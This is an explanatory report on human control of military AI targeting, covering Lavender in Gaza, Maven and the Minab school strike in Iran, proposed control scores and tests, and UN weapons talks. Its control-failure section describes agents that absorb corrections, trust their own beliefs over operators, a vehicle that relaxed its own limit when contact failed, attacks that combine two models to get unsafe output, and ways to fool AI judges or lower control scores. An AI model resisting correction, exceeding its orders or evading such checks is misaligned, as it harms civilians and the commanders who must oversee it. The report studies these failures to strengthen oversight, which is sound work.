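On 3 April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It described an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The investigation is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who, as Common Dreams notes, had served in the war and worked with such tools.

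Lavender marked people, while another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marked buildings and other structures. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. If Lavender marked someone by mistake, the military could therefore strike a family home with no militant in it.

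The military designed Lavender to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. Officers quoted in *‘Lavender’* said that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why it had chosen a name or look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male.

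The officers also said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. They said the army then authorised its wide use.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people cleared for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

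A week after the investigation appeared, the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 conference at Tel Aviv University in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find Hamas members. Abraham had also confirmed that the unit's commander wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book on combining human and artificial intelligence, published under a pen name. A flat denial that Israel had such tools is therefore hard to accept. Neither the recording nor the book shows how long anyone spent reviewing a name in late 2023. On that question, the error rate and the sweeping approval, the public still has only conflicting accounts from anonymous officers and the military.

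### What 20 seconds of review can catch

If the officers' figures are right, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which five people working eight-hour days could finish in just over five days. At an hour per name, 100 people working the same hours would need about six and a half weeks without a day off. An army at war could find 100 people to do this, but the longer reviews would have slowed the bombing.

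A 10 per cent error rate means that 3,700 people are wrongly marked. The number who stay on the list depends on how many of these errors the reviewers catch.

| Share of errors caught | Wrongly marked people still on the list |
|---|---|
| None | 3,700 |
| 20 per cent | 2,960 |
| 50 per cent | 1,850 |
| 80 per cent | 740 |
| 95 per cent | 185 |

Checking only that a target is male would leave the result near the top of the table. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most people marked by mistake in these ways would be men, so a reviewer listening for a male voice would approve them as targets. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to check the underlying intelligence, for example to find out whose phone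 it was.

These figures count people who were marked, and the army did not attack all of them. The 10 per cent figure could be too high or too low. It came from one sample, and nobody outside the military can check the officers' account of it. The test was whether a person belonged to an armed group, so a clerk on the group's payroll could count as a correct result even if killing him would be unlawful.

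If the military is right that analysts examined every target independently, the outcome would be much further down the table. An outsider could settle much of the dispute by rechecking a few hundred approved names.

### What US forces have said about AI in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day and more than 400 a day over the month. Many people work in parallel and planners had prepared targets before the war, so 86 seconds is not how long each review took. But at that rate, people had to finish a large amount of checking before the strikes.

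Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said in a video released on 11 March that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he added. DefenseScoop observed that he did not name any system. A Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI screened incoming data first so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, Cooper said that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express.

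News organisations identified the system as Maven. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes, and that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure its funding. Maven also drew on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude embedded, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times, in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, states that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

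### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died, though counts differ. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building.

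The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, but the Pentagon has not published the findings. Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the school stood on an "active IRGC [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even if he is right, a school in use remains a civilian building.

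Reporters' accounts of how the site came to be on the target list rely mostly on unnamed officials. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the analyst's note went unread and that the military's systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

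Maven's role is less clear. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, said that Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered or carried out the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite imagery, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

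The two accounts are compatible. If the database already listed a naval base at that spot, Maven could have passed on the old label without misidentifying anything itself. People who assumed that somebody had checked the label would have received it quickly, along with hundreds of others. As in the Patriot shootdown of the Navy jet, more approvers would not have helped if they all worked from the same record.

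If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, the failure was one of restraint. Staff could see that the intelligence was old, and people had the authority to leave the site off the list. Either no rule blocked a strike while a warning was unresolved, or they did not follow it. Hudson points to a similar gap after a strike has killed many civilians, when nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and publish an account.

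*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 had called for this kind of work, including real-time mapping of where civilians were, but the administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Nobody can show that a full team would have caught this one site among a thousand, but a recent photograph of a school playground is clear evidence, and employing ten people costs little compared with a campaign of 13,000 strikes.

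Little of this account is official. US officials have confirmed that Central Command used AI tools, that it struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and that the military opened an investigation led by an outside officer. Both the UN mission and the preliminary inquiry found that US missiles hit the school. Accounts of the unread note, the ignored alerts and Maven's recommendation come from anonymous sources, although several news organisations heard about the outdated intelligence from their own sources.

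Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The report is thin, but the idea is reasonable. Software can compare thousands of old database entries with new satellite images far faster than analysts can, and could have identified the school at Minab. It would have needed the new images, because the database listed the Minab site as a naval base.

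### Speed, accuracy and the charge of rubber-stamping

The military values these systems mainly for their speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in a demonstration, a US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials valued being able to select and reselect targets so quickly that Iranian forces could not rebuild. A missile launcher may stay in the open for only minutes, so it will have moved if staff take a day to approve the target.

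If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, as in the corps's figures, the staff time for each target falls to a hundredth, so an hour becomes 36 seconds. A commander could instead keep 200 people and assign 180 of them to checking targets, which would still free 90% of the original staff. Hawkins's description of analysts concentrating on verification implies a similar arrangement, but Central Command has not published how many people verified targets in Iran or how long they took.

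AI might also make fewer mistakes than tired staff officers, though no published figure shows this for Iran. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. AI has improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026. They also measure only how well the software identifies objects, which was not the problem at Minab.

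People also made deadly targeting errors before militaries had much AI. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". In Lewis's view, AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors happen faster, and militaries seldom get features that prevent civilian harm because they seldom ask for them. A tool that blocked strikes on any target with no image from the past year would be simple to build.

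Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have so little time to review each package of intelligence that meaningful human control becomes increasingly difficult. He also said that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the machine does so much of the work of combining intelligence. Defense One drew a similar conclusion from Minab, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps.

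Feldstein also argues that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. This weakens the argument that careful review would have taken too long, at least for fixed sites such as a school building, where a planner would have lost very little by spending another day on checks. It does not show that slower strikes would have worked better, because many things besides targeting decide a war.

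The charge of rubber-stamping fits Gaza closely if the officers told the truth, because a reviewer who checks only a person's sex is not checking why the system selected that person. The charge remains unproven for the Iran campaign as a whole. Minab is one strike out of more than 13,000, and it came to light because the dead were schoolchildren, whereas a mistaken strike on a warehouse would not have attracted reporters.

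### The records that could settle the dispute

An outsider who wanted to know whether approval was real would need five kinds of record:

- the time at which each proposed target reached a reviewer, and the time of the decision;
- the images and reports that the reviewer opened, with their dates;
- every warning on the screen, and the name of whoever overrode it;
- the share of proposals that reviewers rejected, and their reasons;
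- a check after the event on a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint.

The number of rejections means little unless someone later checks whether the approved targets were correct. Suppose reviewers rejected one proposal in a thousand. If a later check found that a tenth of the approved targets were wrong, their approval was a formality. If it found almost none wrong, the machine was accurate, but the reviewers might have examined its proposals carefully or barely looked at them. An auditor would have to check what they opened and for how long to find out. Lewis also emphasizes whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

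These records would also matter in court. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* discusses whether a mistake relieves commanders of criminal responsibility. A commander who approved a site after seeing recent images of a military base has a much stronger claim to an honest mistake than one who dismissed a warning that the images were years old.

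The armed forces hold nearly all of this evidence. The Israeli military has published neither Lavender's error rate nor its review times. In the United States, the investigators' findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the later delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years. On 13 July, a group of lawmakers demanded that Congress receive the complete, unredacted investigation, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November, and by 26 November the Pentagon had still released nothing.

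The Associated Press reconstructed the strike in July, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran under the title *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The article drew on work by Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths. Airwars spent months searching open sources for the names and ages of the dead, as described in its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Researchers can establish from such sources who was in the school, but without the files they cannot find out who approved the target or how long that person looked at it.

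## Tests and scores proposed for human control of military AI

The records could show whether anyone properly checked a target in Gaza or Iran, but only after the strike. A commander needs to know during a mission whether people still control the machine, and a procurement officer needs to know before buying it whether they will be able to. The most precise of several recent proposals scores human control from 0 to 1.

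In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) designed this score for military AI agents that interpret orders in ordinary language, plan many steps ahead and work in groups. Sahoo treats human control as a quantity that can fall within minutes and that a commander can restore, whereas policymakers usually treat it as something a system either has or lacks.

### Six ways to lose control of an agent

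Sahoo lists six failures that more capable software makes possible or worse. An older drone that flies between fixed coordinates, for example, cannot misinterpret an order or generate objections to it. Sahoo gives each failure a measurement from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measurement | Alert below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the commander did not intend | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
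| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's assessment | 1 − largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum gap | 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | 1 − irreversibility spent ÷ budget | 0.3 |
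| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | 1 − time since last confirmed briefing ÷ maximum time | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | Agents treat one another as suspect and stop taking orders | Share of the group that responds and behaves as ordered | 0.7 |

The countermeasures fall into three groups. Preventive measures begin before deployment, when officers write down what typical orders mean and testers plant false intelligence to see whether the agent still interprets the orders correctly. The agent must also make at least 90 per cent of the intended change after a large correction, such as an order to abort, and at least 60 per cent after a moderate one. During a mission, the agent has an "irreversibility budget". Reading a database scores 0 and transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1. When the agent's total reaches the budget, it must stop and ask.

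Detective measures include the score and "control probes". These probes are harmless orders that the agent cannot tell from routine ones, such as an order to turn a secondary sensor slightly. An agent that ignores them may soon ignore an order that matters. As a corrective measure, a commander can reset an agent's disputed beliefs and make it rebuild them from approved sources, or cut an unresponsive drone off from the group.

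### The Control Quality Score

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measurements, and it determines how much the agents may do:

- above 0.8, they operate normally;
- from 0.6 to 0.8, the commander adds briefings and probes;
- from 0.4 to 0.6, they may take only reversible actions, and their budgets freeze;
- from 0.2 to 0.4, they hold position and protect themselves, and a person must authorise each action;
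- below 0.2, they carry out a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base.

Software outside the agents enforces the restrictions, so an agent cannot reason its way around them. Any score below 0.6 also leads to a review after the mission.

The score is the minimum of its readings, so it has no weights, and five good readings cannot offset a bad one. Someone still has to choose the correction target, the maximum gap in confidence, the budget and the longest time between briefings, and these choices affect the score much as weights would. Sahoo does not derive these values or the thresholds from data, and says that the measurements still need calibration. The score has been demonstrated only on an invented mission, and nobody has validated it on a real system.

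### Eight drones at a river crossing

In that mission, eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing, each with an irreversibility budget of 5. At minute 23, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three drones accept it. At minute 28, the commander orders all of them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. At minute 33, the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

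| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Briefing | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

At minute 28, the minimum of the six readings was 0.58, which stopped the drones from taking irreversible actions for about five minutes, until the reset. An average of the readings would have been 0.78, and the drones would have stayed free to take those actions.

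Sahoo's figures appear to use inconsistent targets. The disobedient drone made 40 per cent of the intended change, which Sahoo divides by a target of 0.6 to get a correction reading of 0.67, but the figures for the other times imply a target of 1. With that target, the correction reading at minute 28 and the score would both be 0.40, on the edge of the level at which a person must authorise each action. With a reading of 0.67, the disobedience does not set off the correction alert. It does not affect the score either, because the belief reading is lower, so a drone could ignore most of an order without changing the score that its commander watches.

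The budget is the other problem. By minute 33, a drone has spent 1.45 of its 5 points, and spending cannot go down. Yet in Sahoo's scenario the score recovers to 0.86 at minute 45, which would require a budget of more than 10. The rules let a commander top up a budget, but the scenario mentions no top-up. Any drone that spends over two-fifths of its budget also pulls the score below 0.6, which freezes the budget before the drone reaches the point at which it must stop and ask. A commander in a hurry could also get a better score by doubling the budget, without changing what the drones do.

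Both faults look repairable. For example, testers could set one correction target for each type of order and exclude the budget from the minimum.

### What a high score can hide

A harder problem to fix is that the score measures agreement between the operator and the machine, and they can agree on something false. If Central Command's software and staff both mistook the school in Minab for a military site, their beliefs did not differ, and the belief reading would have been a perfect 1. This problem does not arise in the scenario because the commander is right. If the sensor data had been true, the score would have fallen and recovered in the same way, and the reset would have erased a correct finding.

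Automation bias would raise the score. An officer who adopts the machine's confidence as their own never disagrees with it and rarely issues a correction that the machine could resist. The reviewers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name could have scored well on the belief reading. Regular briefings do not solve this, since an officer can confirm one without reading it. None of the six readings measures whether the officer had time to think, though Sahoo accepts that the demands on operators need testing.

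A low score is more informative than a high one, but an enemy can use false data to lower the score and force healthy drones to stop working. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance". Suggested defences include keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. These measures would make the system harder to manipulate, but also harder for a legislature or another country to check.

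### Testing the person and the machine together

In June 2026, the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established test methods could support such promises. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts.

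Richard and colleagues conclude that the usual methods assume a system will stay much as it was when tested, but an agent with a lasting memory changes as it works, even without software updates. Testing the parts separately is not enough either. They cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. They infer most of the problems from how agents work, not from military trials, and secret programmes may already have solved some of them.

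They write that supervision works only when the system behaves predictably and the person supervising it is aware of the situation, has enough time and authority to intervene, and has a manageable workload. They do not assess how to test for these conditions, and they call this the largest gap in the field. Their examples, and their methods for testing machines, suggest what trials could look like before a system is fielded.

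*Awareness.* In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next without marking which parts are observations and which are its own guesses. Testers could pause a simulated watch at random, ask the officer which contacts a sensor had detected and what the agent would do next, and compare the answers with the agent's log.

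*Predictability.* Richard and colleagues recommend running an agent many times on the same task from the same starting point to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. Officers could then try to predict what it would do in new cases. If their predictions were often wrong, they would need more training or the agent would need a narrower job.

To measure *time to intervene*, testers could plant an error and record how long it takes to cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 90 seconds. If an officer needs 40 seconds to notice the error and give an order, and the correction needs another 60 seconds to reach every agent that has acted on the mistake, the correction arrives 10 seconds too late.

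A trial could raise the number of recommendations per hour until officers began to miss too many planted errors, and the army could then cap the system's output below that rate. Without a cap, the agent determines how quickly officers must review its proposals. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent constantly proposes new tasks for military units, and the officer has the least time for each proposal when the fighting is most intense. Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record how often officers reject a proposal and why, because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when officers start approving out of habit.

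Richard and colleagues treat approval for use as a continuing decision, with set conditions under which old evidence expires. Testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. If the two behaved differently, the officers would need testing again as well as the agent, because they would have learned to supervise the earlier behaviour.

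Automated grading would make this cheaper, but they report that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Sahoo's score could have the same problem, because comparing the meanings of orders quickly would probably require an AI judge.

### Decisions made before the mission

A watch officer who passes every test may still have little influence over what a weapon does. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a chain of judgments. Designers choose the training data and the display, commanders set the area, targets and duration of a mission, and operators guide, watch and stop the system. Operators in some ways have the least control of the three groups, although they get the most public attention.

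The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had about a minute to undo earlier mistakes by programmers and route planners.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) turns the same idea into a toolkit. The University of Southern Denmark published it with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, after consulting 49 specialists in law, technology, politics and military affairs. The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to foresee what a system will do, decide on a suitable action in time, and affect how the system is used. Its recommendations cover nine stages of a system's life, from the decision to develop it through to its retirement.

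Before development, officials should decide where AI is unsuitable and how much risk they will accept. Operators should help design the display, and independent auditors should test the system without relying on the seller's claims. During use, the force should log how it selects targets and record data as an airliner's black box does. Afterwards, reviewers should decide whether to keep, change, pause or withdraw the system.

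*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (2025), an earlier document from the same project, is blunter in places. Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode prepared it with the project's team and specialists. It warns against reducing people's decisions to "a veto or nominal approval" and says that armed forces should not buy a system whose behaviour they cannot understand and predict. It recommends limits on speed, with an exception for threats such as incoming missiles. It also suggests contracts that require suppliers to modify a system at no extra charge if changes in its behaviour weaken human control. Such a clause would give a buyer real power if someone measured those changes.

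The toolkit calls for precise metrics but supplies none, so two armies could both claim to follow it while giving their officers very different amounts of time. It records the practices specialists recommend but does not test whether they lead to better decisions. It is also not binding. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the toolkit's long-term effect depends on people adjusting their own practices. The AutoPractices Project also expects agentic AI to require changes to some of its advice.

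### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), toolkit contributors Adam Hepworth and Zena Assaad and their colleagues argue that the goal should be command instead of control. They say "control" implies direct supervision, which often needs a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines worth having. They prefer the model of mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and a subordinate decides how to carry it out.

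They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, learns that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it.

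On a one-hour journey, the limit would be three minutes and the detour would take just over four, so few people would want the vehicle to wait by the tree. But Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as originally unapproved and still present it as a success for mission command. The vehicle relaxed its own limit when nobody answered. Under Sahoo's proposal, by contrast, an agent that misses a scheduled briefing may take only reversible actions until contact returns. Under the command model in the story, an enemy who jams the radio gives the machine more freedom. If the vehicle were armed, the same reasoning could let it attack something outside its orders because it could not request approval.

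The proposal could therefore permit less supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) had already made a similar objection to a Dutch approach under which humans exercise control through commanders' planning. They called that approach "overly permissive" and thought other definitions were too restrictive. They blamed both problems on the search for one formula to cover every weapon and use.

Hepworth and colleagues would delegate tasks to machines with tested limits on behaviour, regular reports and a human commander who remains responsible. Their case is strong where the alternative is to abandon a wounded soldier or send more people into danger. Their comparison of a machine with a human subordinate is weaker, because a vehicle that exceeds its orders cannot face a court martial as a lieutenant could. They would base accountability on the military unit as a whole, whereas Santoni de Sio and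 van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

The commander in the story could have avoided much of the difficulty by adding one sentence to the order to specify how long a detour the vehicle could take if it lost contact and when it must turn back.

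## International talks: the UN weapons convention and Britain's 2026 proposal

Diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have spent more than a decade discussing what limits commanders should set in advance for autonomous weapons.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The usual example of an early ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 members had joined that protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

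The members decide by consensus, which helps keep the major military powers in the talks but also lets any one member block a proposal.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members first decided to discuss these weapons in 2013. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft called the rolling text after each round of talks. The group adopted its final report in September 2026.

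### What the text asks of armed forces

The 18 December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. In a United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

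The September report excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. The target can be a specific group, such as a formation they have identified, but not a class of objects from which the machine picks. The report therefore largely excludes software such as Maven when a person approves each target, however briefly. The US directive makes almost the same distinction.

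The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over weapons that meet the definition. Commanders would have to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. They would also have to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These limits reduce mistakes even if nobody is watching the weapon. A simple estimate shows how:

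Expected wrong strikes = lookalike objects the weapon meets × share it mistakes for targets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone searches 100 square kilometres for mobile radars for five hours. It encounters 1,000 civilian lorries that resemble the radars and mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for radars, so it would wrongly strike five. If the commander cuts the search to 20 square kilometres and one hour, and the lorries are evenly spread, the drone encounters 40 of them. The expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.2 per mission, or one every five missions on average. A cap of two attacks would also limit the damage if the software performed much worse than expected.

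The draft's rules on predicting a weapon's effects concern that error rate. It prohibits using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders in what the weapons can and cannot do, and review later changes that significantly affect how the weapons find or attack targets. A weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle, which relaxed its own limit when nobody answered, might have broken this rule if it had been armed.

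Supervision is the least demanding part. A human must assess the legal obligations, and the weapon must operate under a responsible chain of command, but nobody has to watch it throughout its use. Türkiye put on record that it did not read the September report as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. For deactivation, the December draft accepts either a timely way to switch the weapon off or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself. A drone cut off by jamming could therefore meet the deactivation requirement with a timer that disables it.

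The adopted report is weaker than the draft in several places:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Responsible chain of command, with due regard for ethics | Responsible human command, with no reference to ethics |
| Limits on use | Target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
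| Prediction | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Effects must be understandable, but no specific ban on unpredictable weapons |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-disabling mechanism, or both | Ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible |
| Manufacture | No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions. The final version also no longer mentioned design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants had already complained that the December draft lacked agreed language on predictability,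 traceability and reliability.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture for a more technical reason. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks on 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He left the subject to any future negotiations.

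A commentary published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point concludes that the final report does little more than restate the existing laws of war. Türkiye stated that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, which supports that reading. But the limits on duration and area are more concrete than a general duty to take precautions, because an officer can write them into an order and an investigator can later check whether the weapon stayed within them.

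The December draft does less for visibility. It would require states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations of the laws of war, and it encourages them to exchange legal review practices. It would not require them to publish test results or share investigators' findings with outsiders. A state could comply and the public could still know as little as it does about the strike on Minab.

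### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the group's work. They had several proposals before them, which differed in their deadlines as well as in legal force:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
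| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft to the members' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | Binding protocol | Draft to the members' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The American working paper argued that states could put a non-binding document into effect without waiting for ratification, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven states replied in effect that the group had talked long enough and should settle its remaining disagreements during negotiations.

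Russia had set out its position at a preparatory meeting in September. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate says that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. He calls human control important to compliance but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support and did not call for a treaty. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing.

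Most governments that had taken a position wanted binding rules, though the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 76 states, including 70 of the 128 CCW members, were ready to negotiate from the group's text before the last cuts. It put general support for a binding instrument at 130 states. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 by the middle of the November conference. The legal news service JURIST describes these 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so not all of them were firm supporters of a treaty.

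On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee, which can decide by majority, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Under the CCW's rule, a single member could have blocked a treaty mandate, and both the United States and Russia opposed it.

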